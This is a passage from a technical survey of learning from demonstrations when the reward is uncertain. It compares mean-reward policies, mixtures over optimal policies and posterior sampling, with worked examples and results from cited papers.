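Ramachandran and Amir proved this result in 2007. Suppose the candidates are R₁, R₂ and so on, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on. A policy's average return over the candidates is

Σᵢ Pᵢ × [Σₛ,ₐ occupancy(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a)]

The occupancy is the same under every reward, so one can reorder the sums:

Σₛ,ₐ occupancy(s, a) × [Σᵢ Pᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a)]

The expression in brackets is now the mean reward, so a policy's average return over the candidates equals its return under the mean reward. A policy optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest average return. It also has the lowest average regret, because the average of the optimal returns doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses.

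In the left/right/safe problem, the average returns depend on the probability of reward A:

| Probability of A | left | right | safe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | safe |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 | safe |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | left |

Safe is the best choice when A's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, even though it isn't optimal under either reward. If A's probability were 0.55, a learner that planned only for the more probable reward would go left and earn 0.05 less on average.

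Ramachandran and Amir tested the mean reward in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before its policy became optimal, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With both demonstrators, the mean reward led to much smaller losses than Ng and Russell's algorithm. That algorithm assumes an optimal demonstrator, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

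They also state the theorem more broadly than their proof allows. Their loss combines the regrets from all possible starting states, and they claim that the mean-reward policy minimizes its average however one combines them. The proof works if one adds the regrets, but not if one takes the largest. Suppose there are two starting states, and A and B are two equally likely rewards with these payoffs:

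| | left under A | right under A | left under B | right under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First starting state | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second starting state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The mean-reward policy goes left in the first state and right in the second. Under either reward it loses 1 in one of the two states, so its largest regret is 1 under both. A policy that always goes left has a largest regret of 0 under A and 1.1 under B, or 0.55 on average. The theorem still holds in the usual case, where the distribution over starting states is known and the goal is to maximize average return.

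### The highest standard a single policy can meet

No policy, randomized or not, has a higher average return than the mean-reward policy, so it is the strongest single baseline on average for a learner that can't find out more about the reward. The optimal policy for each candidate reward is a higher standard, but choosing it requires knowing which candidate is the true reward, which the learner doesn't know.

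When A has probability 0.8, a learner that chooses safe has an average regret of 0.4 against the optimal policy for each reward. Going left would still leave an average regret of 0.2. Half of the learner's regret therefore comes from not knowing the reward, and the other half comes from choosing safe instead of left. Comparing the learner with the mean-reward policy, which goes left, measures only the second half.

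A learner can beat this standard if it can gather evidence while it acts. Suppose the agent chooses twice, A and B are equally likely, and the agent sees its reward after the first choice. Playing safe twice earns 1.2. An agent that tries left first earns 0.5 on average, learns which reward is true, and then earns 1, for an average total of 1.5. The mean-reward policy can't do this because policies here depend only on the current state, not on past rewards.

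A high average also doesn't guarantee a high return under the true reward, as the grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues showed.

### Predicting the mean reward

The theorem also means that a learner doesn't need a list of candidate rewards if it can predict the mean reward directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem this way to learn from behavior that fits no simple model of a demonstrator, such as a gesture toward a goal.

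The method needs a collection of earlier tasks, each with recordings of someone's behavior and a set of states labeled with their rewards. A neural network learns to predict the reward in a given state from the recordings, and training minimizes the squared error. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. Suppose the reward is A in 80 percent of the training tasks where the demonstrator goes left, and B in the rest. The best predictions are then 0.8 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.6 for safe, which are the averages in the table above.

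Schwarzer and colleagues extend the proof to continuous states, provided returns are bounded, and show that the learned policy approaches the best possible average return as the number of training tasks grows. If the predicted reward is within δ of the mean reward in every state, any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). Under the mean reward, the policy that is optimal for the predicted reward therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 2δ / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The result assumes that the network can represent the mean reward, that training finds the best fit, that the labeled states cover the whole environment, and that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data.

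The main experiments use a simulated robot arm that has to reach a point or move an object to it. The score is 1 if the arm or object ends at the goal, 0 if it ends as far away as it began, and negative if it ends farther away. In some recordings the arm circles a wrong position, and in others it reaches toward the goal without picking anything up.

| | Reaching, from circling | Moving an object, from circling | Moving an object, from gestures |
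|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reward inference | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best of three imitation methods | −0.93 | 0.00 | 0 or below |

The imitation methods used only recordings of the task being tested. Supervised reward inference had also trained on 1,280 other tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, so its advantage comes largely from this extra information. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task, its score for moving an object after circling demonstrations fell to 0.02. Some failures occurred because the labeled states didn't cover every state the robot could reach, so the predicted reward was wrong in some of them and the robot learned to exploit the errors.

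Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of their method on an older grid benchmark with six kinds of biased demonstrators. This version was trained on about 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, and it recovered nearly all of the return available with the true reward.

These comparisons use the policy trained on the true reward and other learned policies as references, but not the mean-reward policy itself. If a demonstrator errs consistently, a learner that has seen the pattern can work out the goal, so the mean reward is almost the true one. High scores after such demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of how well the method averages when several rewards remain plausible. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the method scored substantially worse when random actions obscured the goal than when the errors were consistent.

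### Multiplying one reward by ten

The mean depends on the scale of each reward as well as on its probability. Suppose A has a probability of 0.8 and we multiply reward B by 10:

| | left | right | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, probability 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ten times reward B, probability 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 2 | 1.68 |

The best choice changes from left to right, even though A is still four times as likely as B. In general, left is best if the multiplier is below 2.67, safe if it is between 2.67 and 6, and right if it is above 6.

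Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator can't reveal the multiplier. If the stakes under B really are ten times as high, going right is the sensible choice. If the multiplier comes from a convention for writing down rewards, it shouldn't affect the choice, but it does. The designer can rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1, which makes left the best choice again, but this means deciding that both rewards matter equally.

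Adding a constant to B raises every policy's average return by the same amount, so the best policy for the average reward stays the same. But such a change made BROIL switch from safe to left when it used the tail risk of absolute returns.

### Three ways to choose a policy for a new environment

Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator rule out some rewards but don't show how probable the rest are, so those probabilities have to come from a prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025 preprint, published at AISTATS 2026) studied which prior to use when the learner has no other information. In their problem, the demonstrator acts in one environment and the learner in another, where actions may have different effects and some states may be off limits. Rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can then have different optimal policies.

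Existing methods differ in their criterion for choosing a policy. Best-case methods pick any reward in the feasible set and plan for it, which works if that reward is the true one. Formally, they choose a policy that minimizes the smallest regret over the rewards in the set. Taken literally, this criterion rules out no policy if the demonstrator is optimal, because a constant reward fits any behavior and gives every policy zero regret.

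Worst-case methods minimize the largest regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli consider this approach potentially too cautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods give each reward a weight and minimize the average regret. By the theorem above, this only requires planning once, for the weighted mean reward. Limits on what the learner may do don't change this, because they only leave fewer policies to compare.

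If A and B are the only candidates, the best-case criterion allows either left or right, and the worst-case criterion selects safe. The average-case criterion also selects safe when A and B are equally likely, but it selects left when A has a probability of 0.8.

Lazzati and Metelli favor the average-case criterion and call the policy it produces the "average" policy. This is the best policy for the mean reward rather than a mixture of optimal policies.

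### Equal weights on rewards favor some policies

Ramachandran and Amir suggested that designers who know nothing about the reward use a uniform prior, which makes every reward value between a lower and an upper limit equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this prior can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

The example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second. The second has two actions, and both keep the agent there. Each of the four actions has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. As γ approaches 1, only the reward that the agent collects forever matters, so staying in the first state is optimal if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second. Each of these three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so staying is optimal with probability 1/3.

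| Choice in the first state | Choice in the second state | Probability that this policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | First action | 1/6 |
| Stay | Second action | 1/6 |
| Leave | First action | 1/3 |
| Leave | Second action | 1/3 |

A prior that treated the four policies equally would give each a probability of 1/4. The uniform prior favors leaving because the second state offers two chances of a high reward, while staying offers only one.

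Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer wants to be neutral about. If rewards were in fact drawn uniformly, leaving would be the better choice more often, and favoring it would be correct. Lazzati and Metelli object that a designer with no knowledge has no basis for favoring it. They also show that, with optimal demonstrators, the preference disappears on average if the transition probabilities are also drawn uniformly at random, so the problem comes from applying the uniform prior to one particular environment.

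### A corrected prior and its average

To treat all deterministic policies equally, Lazzati and Metelli describe a reward by its consequences. Let V(s) be the optimal return from state s, and let loss(s, a) be how much the agent loses by taking action a there and acting optimally afterward. Then

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states) − loss(s, a)

The loss is zero for the optimal action. For a given policy, every choice of values V and non-negative losses produces a reward under which that policy is optimal. The corrected prior is uniform over rewards whose values lie in a range centered on zero and whose losses are at most a constant C.

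If every policy had the same range of values, the prior would still be biased, because the formula that turns values and losses into rewards stretches volume by a factor that depends on the policy. To correct this, Lazzati and Metelli multiply the range of V in each of the S states by that factor to the power −1/S. Together, the S adjustments exactly cancel the stretching, so every deterministic policy has the same probability of being optimal.

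Under this prior, one can work out the mean reward by hand:

1. The values V average zero, because their range is centered on zero.
2. In a state the demonstrator visited, the demonstrated action has no loss. Every other action has a loss between 0 and C, which averages C/2.
3. The mean reward is therefore 0 for the demonstrated action and −C/2 for the others. Adding C/2 and then dividing by C/2 changes these to 1 and 0 without changing the ranking of policies.
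4. In a state the demonstrator never visited, any of the available actions could be optimal, and the prior gives each the same probability. The mean reward of every action is therefore 1 divided by the number of actions.

Only the last step needs the volume correction. In visited states, the demonstrations already show which action is optimal.

A learner can compute the mean reward from a list of the demonstrated states and actions, without sampling from a posterior. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a state, one visit to that state is enough to learn the action. Suppose the demonstrator can visit 20 states and reaches each of them in at least 10 percent of recordings. Then about 60 recordings (log(20/0.05) / 0.1) are enough to recover the mean reward exactly with 95 percent confidence. The formal result also requires each recording to have at least as many steps as there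 are states.

For a demonstrator who always goes left in the left/right/safe problem, the mean reward is 1 for left and 0 for both right and safe. If left is blocked in the new environment, the learner has no reason to prefer safe to right, even if A is the true reward.

A noisy demonstrator provides more information than an optimal one. If action probabilities follow the softmax formula, an action's mean reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action. With reward A and β = 5, this gives 0 for left, −5 for right and −2 for safe. Dividing by 5 and adding 1 gives 1, 0 and 0.6, which is reward A. This formula requires accurate action probabilities, whereas the formula for an optimal demonstrator only requires knowing which actions the person took.

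### A grid with reversed controls

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with five actions, four for moving and one for staying put. In the new environment the four moves are reversed, so the action "right" moves the agent left. In some simulations, certain cells are also off limits. One demonstrator moves right for a few steps and then stops. Another acts partly at random.

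Their reference is the policy whose occupancy in the new environment is closest to the demonstrator's occupancy in the old one. They found that the mean-reward policy behaves similarly, since both try to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states where the demonstrator took them. But the reference gives more weight to states where the demonstrator spent more discounted time, while the mean-reward policy weights all the states the demonstrator visited equally.

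A small calculation shows what repeating actions can mean here. Suppose the demonstrator chose "right" in three neighboring cells and then stayed in the fourth. The learner starts in the first cell, with reversed controls and unvisited cells around the path. The mean reward is 1 for each repeated action and 0 for any other action on the path. Every action in an unvisited cell has a mean reward of 0.2. Two plans have these returns:

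| | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fourth cell and stay there | 1.14 | 17.1 |
| Choose "right", which leads off the path, then step back and repeat | 2.24 | 12.2 |

With γ = 0.95 the learner walks to the fourth cell, but with γ = 0.7 it moves back and forth at the start of the path. If the demonstrator only wanted to reach the fourth cell, the second behavior never succeeds, even though it has the higher return under the mean reward.

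The simulations on the larger grid can't show how often such failures occur. Lazzati and Metelli compare the learned behavior with another policy that repeats the demonstrator's actions, not with an optimal policy for a hidden true reward. Similar behavior shows that the two methods extend the demonstrations similarly, but both could be wrong about the demonstrator's purpose. The simulations also use small grids with deterministic movement and give the learner the demonstrator's policy in every visited state. They don't compare the corrected prior with the uniform one, so they provide no evidence that removing the bias improves behavior.

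Earlier work provides some evidence that the mean reward can mislead in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli show that, for one kind of noisy demonstrator, the mean reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. They note that previous researchers had considered using this reward. Those researchers found that it could cause errors in new environments and added assumptions to narrow down the reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead justify the logarithm as the choice with the smallest average regret when no such assumptions are available.

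## A mixture over optimal policies

The mixture over optimal policies draws one of the candidate rewards at random, according to their probabilities, and follows the policy that is optimal for that reward until the episode ends. Unlike the mean-reward policy, it doesn't compromise between the candidates. In the left/right/safe problem with rewards A and B equally likely, it goes left half the time and right half the time. If A has a probability of 0.8, it goes left 80 percent of the time. It never plays safe, because safe isn't optimal under either reward.

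The probabilities can come from a prior or a posterior. Javed and colleagues mention a prior learned from earlier tasks, and posteriors based on demonstrations, on preferences between demonstrations, or on a rough hand-written reward function. A mixture weighted by a posterior gets closer to the optimal policy for the true reward as evidence accumulates, whereas one weighted by a prior doesn't change with more demonstrations.

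Any bias in the prior carries over to the mixture. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In the two-state problem that illustrated this, leaving the first state is optimal with probability of about 2/3 when γ is close to 1, so before any demonstrations the mixture leaves about two thirds of the time. The mean reward under the same prior is zero for every action, so it favors neither choice.

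### One draw per episode or one per step

In another version of the mixture, the learner averages the action probabilities of all the optimal policies in each state and picks an action from that average. This is the same as drawing a reward and following its optimal policy when the problem has a single step, but it can be much worse over several steps.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with one goal two cells to the left and another two cells to the right. The demonstrator wants one of them, with equal probability, and the agent has time for two steps. If the agent picks a goal at random and walks there, it reaches the wanted goal half the time. If it averages the two optimal policies at every step, it moves left or right with equal probability each time, so it reaches the wanted goal a quarter of the time and ends up back in the middle half the time. With goals ten cells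 away and ten steps, picking a goal once still succeeds half the time, while averaging at every step succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses a similar chain of states. The reward at the far end is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every move toward it carries a small penalty. Walking to the end is optimal if the final reward is +1, and leaving at once is optimal if it is −1. Walking part of the way and then leaving is never optimal, but on a long chain an agent that redraws at every step does this almost half the time.

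A learner can still turn the mixture into an ordinary policy that depends only on the current state. It has to average the occupancies of the optimal policies instead of their action probabilities:

probability of action a in state s = Σᵢ Pᵢ × occupancyᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ Pᵢ × occupancyᵢ(s)

Here occupancyᵢ(s) is the sum of occupancyᵢ(s, a) over all actions. In the corridor, the two policies visit the middle equally often, so the converted policy first moves left or right with equal probability. Only the policy for the left goal visits the cell to the left of the middle. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy for moving left from there is 0.9, and the other policy's is 0. The converted policy therefore always continues left from that cell, and it reaches the wanted goal half the time.

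The converted policy has the same occupancy as the mixture, so it has the same expected return under every reward function, but individual episodes can still differ. Suppose the agent passes two forks in a row, and one optimal policy takes the upper path at both while the other takes the lower path at both. If each upper path gives a reward of 1, the mixture's return is either 2 or 0. The converted policy chooses each path with probability 1/2 at each fork, so its return is 1 half the time. Ignoring discounting, both average 1. But if success requires taking the upper path twice, the mixture succeeds half the time and the converted policy a quarter of the time. For the converted policy to match the mixture's success rate, the description of the state at the second fork has to include what the agent did at the first.

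### Copying people who want different things

The main reason to use the mixture as a reference is that imitation produces it when demonstrators have different goals. Suppose many people each act optimally for their own reward, 80 percent of them have reward A and the rest have B, and the recordings don't reveal who has which. A perfect copy of this group goes left 80 percent of the time. If it then acts on behalf of a random member of the group, its average return is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so a learner with a higher average must be doing something other than copying. Each demonstrator got a return of 1 under their own reward, so perfect copying loses 0.32 even though no one made a mistake.

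In longer episodes, the result depends on what the imitator remembers. Suppose it predicts each action from everything that has happened so far in the episode. After a step to the left in the corridor, only recordings of people heading for the left goal match the history, so the imitator continues left. In general, each action makes some demonstrators more likely than others, and multiplying the imitator's predictions gives

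probability of the actions a₁ … a_T = Σᵢ Pᵢ × πᵢ(a₁ in s₁) × … × πᵢ(a_T in s_T)

where πᵢ is the policy optimal for the i-th reward. These are exactly the probabilities one gets by drawing a reward and following its optimal policy throughout.

An imitator without memory can also do well if it learns from complete recordings. In these recordings, demonstrators enter the cell left of the middle only when heading for the left goal, so all of them continue left from there. Counting the actions taken in each cell therefore gives the converted policy, at least when the counts use the same discounting as the occupancies.

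The advantage disappears if the training states don't come from the demonstrators' own episodes. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on many tasks. Each example paired some recorded interactions with a separately drawn state, and the network had to predict an optimal action in that state. In the corridor, both kinds of demonstrator would label the cell left of the middle, half with "left" and half with "right". A network with no other information would choose left or right with equal probability in every cell and reach the wanted goal a quarter of the time.

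For their theoretical analysis, Lee and colleagues therefore also let the network see the states it has visited and the actions it has taken in the current episode. They prove that its behavior then has the same distribution as drawing a task from the posterior over tasks and following that task's optimal policy. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and that whoever collected the recorded interactions chose actions using only the observed history. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) restates the result by saying that the network implicitly forms a posterior over tasks, samples one, and acts optimally for it.

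Using one's own past actions this way works for sticking to a draw, but it's a mistake when inferring what a person wants. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes how an assistant that treats its own inaction so far as evidence could conclude that the person has a goal they need no help with. The paper's own assistant updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) also uses causal calculus, which treats an agent's own actions as interventions, to update the weights on optimal policies. But its agent samples actions from the weighted policies as it goes. In the corridor, that would leave the weights at one half after the first step and bring back the coin flips.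 To reach the goal half the time, a learner has to remember its draw separately from its beliefs about the reward.

A real imitator also has a limited number of recordings. If 56 of 100 recorded people go left in a group that is evenly split, the copy goes left 56 percent of the time. It then does slightly too well under A and slightly too badly under B, but another sample of 100 people is just as likely to err the other way. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that such errors do little harm on average. If the demonstrator randomizes, an imitator that copies the observed action frequencies falls short by at most about S × H² × log N / N, where S is the number of states, H the episode length and N the number of recordings. This bound is only a factor of log N worse than the one for a demonstrator who never randomizes, and it doesn't depend on the number of actions. The result covers one demonstrator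 who randomizes separately at each step. A group of people with fixed goals is slightly different, because each person's choices within an episode are linked.

The choice between the mixture and the mean-reward policy can also depend on what a network learns to predict. In the method by Schwarzer and colleagues, a network that predicts rewards learns the mean reward, but they also propose a variant that predicts optimal actions. With 80/20 odds, planning for the mean reward gives left every time, while a classifier for the optimal action gives probabilities of 0.8 for left, 0.2 for right and 0 for safe. Drawing actions from these probabilities gives the mixture, but loses the information that safe is almost as good as the best action.

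### Why drawing can't beat the best single policy

The mixture never has a higher average return than the mean-reward policy. Its average return is

Σᵢ Pᵢ × (average return of the policy optimal for Rᵢ)

By the theorem on mean rewards, no policy has a higher average return than the mean-reward policy. Every term in parentheses is therefore at most the mean-reward policy's average return, and so is their weighted average. This holds as long as the draw is independent of the true reward, which it must be if the learner has no information beyond the probabilities.

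The running example shows how large the gap can be:

| Probability of A | Mixture | Random policy | Safe | Mean-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.533 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.533 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

At even odds, the mixture does worse than the random policy, which plays safe a third of the time. The mixture does better than the random policy once the probability of A exceeds about 0.63, and better than always playing safe once it exceeds about 0.72. When the probability of A is 0.95, the mixture's regret against the optimal policy for each reward averages 0.095, nearly twice the mean-reward policy's 0.05. If safe gave a reward of 0.99 and the odds were even, the mixture's average regret would be 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the mean-reward policy.

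The two policies have the same average return only if every policy the mixture can draw is also optimal for the mean reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers cases where the mean-reward policy has no average regret and is therefore optimal under every candidate. Even then, the mixture can do worse if some rewards have several optimal policies. Suppose the candidates are reward A and a constant reward. Going left is optimal under both. But a learner that draws the constant reward may go right, which is also optimal under that reward, and get a return of zero if A is the true reward. The mixture isn't fully defined until the designer decides how to break such ties.

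### Scale, stakes and the worst case

Multiplying reward B by ten changed the mean-reward policy from left to right at 80/20 odds. The mixture stays the same, because going right is still the optimal policy for B and has a weight of 0.2. Adding a constant to B doesn't change the mixture either. This invariance is useful when the demonstrations don't reveal how large the rewards are and the designer doesn't want an arbitrary choice of units to determine what the learner does.

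This works only if the weights stay fixed. If the designer infers them from a noisy demonstrator, they depend on the scale of the rewards again. For example, with a softmax demonstrator, β = 1 and even prior odds, observing one step to the left raises the probability of A to 0.73 if the alternative is B, but to 0.9999 if the alternative is ten times B, because a demonstrator who would lose that much more reward by going left would almost never do so.

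Because the mixture ignores the scale of the rewards, it also ignores how much is at stake. If B is replaced with a reward of 0.999 for left and 1 for right, again with a probability of 0.2, the mixture still goes right 20 percent of the time. Each time it does, it gives up 1 if A is true and gains only 0.001 if the new reward is true.

The mixture can protect against the worst case when the candidates have no good compromise. If we lower the payoff of safe from 0.6 to 0.4 and keep the odds even, the mixture earns 0.5 under both rewards. Safe earns 0.4, the random policy 0.467, and left and right each earn 0 under one of the rewards. No policy can guarantee more than 0.5, because any policy's returns under A and B add up to at most 1. Here too, the mixture has the same average return as left and right, 0.5.

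This protection depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.8 on the optimal policy for A and 0.2 on the one for B, the mixture's expected return is only 0.2 if B is true. Even weights also stop giving the best worst case if one reward is larger. If going right yields 3 under B instead of 1, going left with probability 0.75 guarantees an expected return of 0.75, while the even mixture's is only 0.5 under A. A designer who wants the best worst case has to compute the weights that achieve it, and these generally differ from the probabilities of the rewards. The guarantee also holds only on average over the draw, so in any single episode the even mixture has a 50% chance of yielding nothing.

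### Posterior sampling: the same draw for another purpose

The mixture is better known as a way of exploring in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls it Thompson sampling or probability matching, and traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson. Before each episode, the learner picks a policy at random, choosing each one with the probability that it is optimal given what the learner has seen so far.

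*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyzes posterior sampling for Markov decision processes and credits the idea to Strens. The learner draws a complete model of the environment from its posterior, computes the optimal policy for that model, follows it for one episode, and then updates the posterior. Because the method needs only one sample per episode, it can be practical even when computing the whole posterior is not.

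Randomness is useful here because the learner observes rewards. In the left/right/safe problem with even odds, it earns 0.5 on average in the first episode, learns from the result which reward is true, and earns 1 in every later episode. Its expected total over ten episodes is 9.5, compared with 6 for playing safe each time. An imitator that never sees a reward learns nothing from going left or right, so it would keep averaging 0.5 per episode, for a total of 5. The usual argument for posterior sampling therefore doesn't apply to imitation.

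Lee and colleagues compared their network with several references, including Thompson sampling, on 200 new problems, each with five options whose unknown average payoffs lay between 0 and 1. When the network made a single choice based on a fixed set of recorded payoffs, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than picking the option with the highest observed average. It again did about as well as Thompson sampling when it collected payoffs itself over 500 choices, although they hadn't trained it to explore.

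In a second experiment, the payoffs of different options were related, so trying one option gave information about others. Lee and colleagues trained the network on data from a Thompson sampler that ignored this relation. The network learned to use the relation and did significantly better than the sampler that produced its data. A learner may therefore beat this reference because it has a better posterior, rather than because it makes better decisions under uncertainty.

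Posterior sampling can also perform far worse than the best plan. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a tree in which one leaf holds a pot of gold with a reward of 100 and every other leaf holds a tiger with a reward of −10. The agent can sense where the gold is for a penalty of 0.1. The best plan is to sense once and then walk to the gold in each of T episodes, which earns 100T − 0.1 in total. Posterior sampling never senses, because the optimal policy for any sampled gold location is to go straight there. With eight leaves, its first episode earns an average of (100 − 7 × 10) / 8 = 3.75, compared with 99.9 for the best plan. The gap grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

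The mean-reward policy has the same weakness. All leaves in the tree have the same mean reward, so this policy also earns 3.75. Neither reference shows how much a learner could gain by asking or looking first.

### Assistants compared with imitators

Researchers rarely use the mixture explicitly as a baseline for imitators when the reward is unknown, and it has no standard name in that role. The closest comparisons come from research on assistants that help a person whose goal they can't observe.

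Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a task in a simplified version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation reference comes close to the pooled demonstrators described above. They recorded five people building houses and trained a model of a human builder on the recordings. This model then built 10,000 houses with access to the plans. They removed the plans from the recordings of these builds and trained a second network to predict the builder's actions. This network has to average over all the houses the builder might be building, given what it has observed so far. They also trained a version of it further on recordings of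 an experienced player acting as assistant, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best one.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to plan. They tested each assistant in 1,000 episodes with a simulated builder:

| | Share of the house completed | Actions by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
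|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitator of builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator trained further on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitators saved the builder four or five actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 66. In a separate study, people rated the further-trained imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0.

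A pure mixture would do badly under this task's block rewards. Suppose a spot should hold wood with probability 0.4, stone with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise. Placing wood there has an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and placing stone 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An assistant that draws one plausible house and builds it would place wood 40 percent of the time and stone 30 percent of the time, earning an average of −0.2 at this spot, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

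Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by sampling the imitator's actions at a low temperature, which makes likely actions more likely. The imitator then builds only where it's confident about what the person will do. In the left/right/safe problem with 80/20 odds, a temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the imitator goes left 94 percent of the time. Its average return rises from 0.68 to 0.765, which makes it a harder reference to beat than the mixture itself.

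In other respects the reference was weaker than a perfect copy of optimal builders. The builder model that produced the 10,000 recordings completed 71 percent of a house in 20 minutes when working alone, compared with 95 percent for people. Imitating a builder is also different from helping one, because an assistant that predicts the next block may just place the block the person was about to place. The large gap therefore shows that planning for an uncertain goal helped a lot in this task, but not how much of the gap is due to drawing from the mixture instead of planning.

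Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared an assistant called CLIPS with a reference that draws one goal. CLIPS infers the probability of each goal from a person's actions and instructions, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Like the mean-reward policy, it looks for an action that works well across the possible goals. In one test, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. A learner that draws one gem could choose the other door.

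The reference, which they call a naive literal listener, draws one possible meaning of the instruction and makes an optimal plan for it. If someone asks for a red key and there are three, it might fetch any of them. They tested the assistants on 30 puzzles with doors and keys, with these results relative to CLIPS:

| | Length of the plan | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 1.00 |
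| CLIPS without the person's actions | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| Naive literal listener | 1.54 | 1.52 |

The listener ignores what the person has been doing, which by itself makes the task harder. This doesn't seem to be the only reason it does worse, because the version of CLIPS in the middle row also uses only the instruction and still does better. Unlike the listener, that version judges an instruction by the goals that would explain it, and it weighs the possible goals instead of drawing one meaning. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference helps.

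### Floor, ceiling or neither

The mixture is a sensible check on training when its weights match the actual mix of demonstrators. Perfect copying reaches the mixture's score without any reasoning about what the demonstrators want, so an imitator that scores lower has failed even to copy. But the mixture doesn't work as a minimum for good behavior. At even odds, the random policy and a learner that always plays safe both score higher. A learner can also score below the mixture deliberately. With the original payoffs and 95/5 odds, always playing safe averages 0.6 and the mixture averages 0.905, but if B is true, playing safe still scores 0.6 while the mixture scores 0.05.

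A learner trained only to reproduce behavior can score higher than the mixture without learning more about the reward, so the mixture isn't a ceiling for imitation, even though every policy in it is optimal for someone. At 80/20 odds, always picking the most frequent action instead of sampling from the mixture raises the average return from 0.68 to 0.8. Many classifiers are used this way, so a score above the mixture's may only reflect how the evaluator turns predictions into actions.

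Picking the most frequent action doesn't always improve on the mixture. If reward B is ten times as large, going left still averages 0.8 at 80/20 odds, while the mixture averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.04 because it sometimes goes right. The mean-reward policy always goes right and averages 2. An evaluator who wants to know whether a learner takes the size of the rewards into account should compare it with the mean-reward policy. The mixture is the better reference for the narrower question of whether the learner does more than reproduce a group's behavior, provided the evaluator also reports the score for the mixture's most frequent action.

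## Simulated tasks whose score is hidden from the learner

In most experiments on imitation learning, researchers hide the score of a video game or simulated robot from the learner and use it afterward to grade the result, so the evaluator doesn't need a list of candidate rewards or probabilities for them. Comparing the learner with a random policy and an expert is enough to interpret the raw score.

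### A scale from random to expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested their method this way on simulated robots. They trained expert policies on each simulator's reward, then gave recordings of these experts, without rewards, to their method and its competitors. They used the same reward to compare the resulting policies.

The usual scale for such results is

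scaled score = (learner's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

An imitator with the same occupancy as the expert has a scaled score of 1 whatever the hidden reward is. If the expert is optimal, the scaled score is 1 minus the normalized regret under the true reward.

For example, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, report that Ho and Ermon's method averaged 370.2 points in the video game Space Invaders after learning from ten demonstrations comparable to one that scored 600. A policy with only 25 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning scored 195.3 and can stand in for the random policy. The scaled score is then (370.2 − 195.3) / (600 − 195.3) = 0.43. If the bottom of the scale is instead a policy that never presses a button, which scores 0, the scaled score is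 370.2 / 600 = 0.62.

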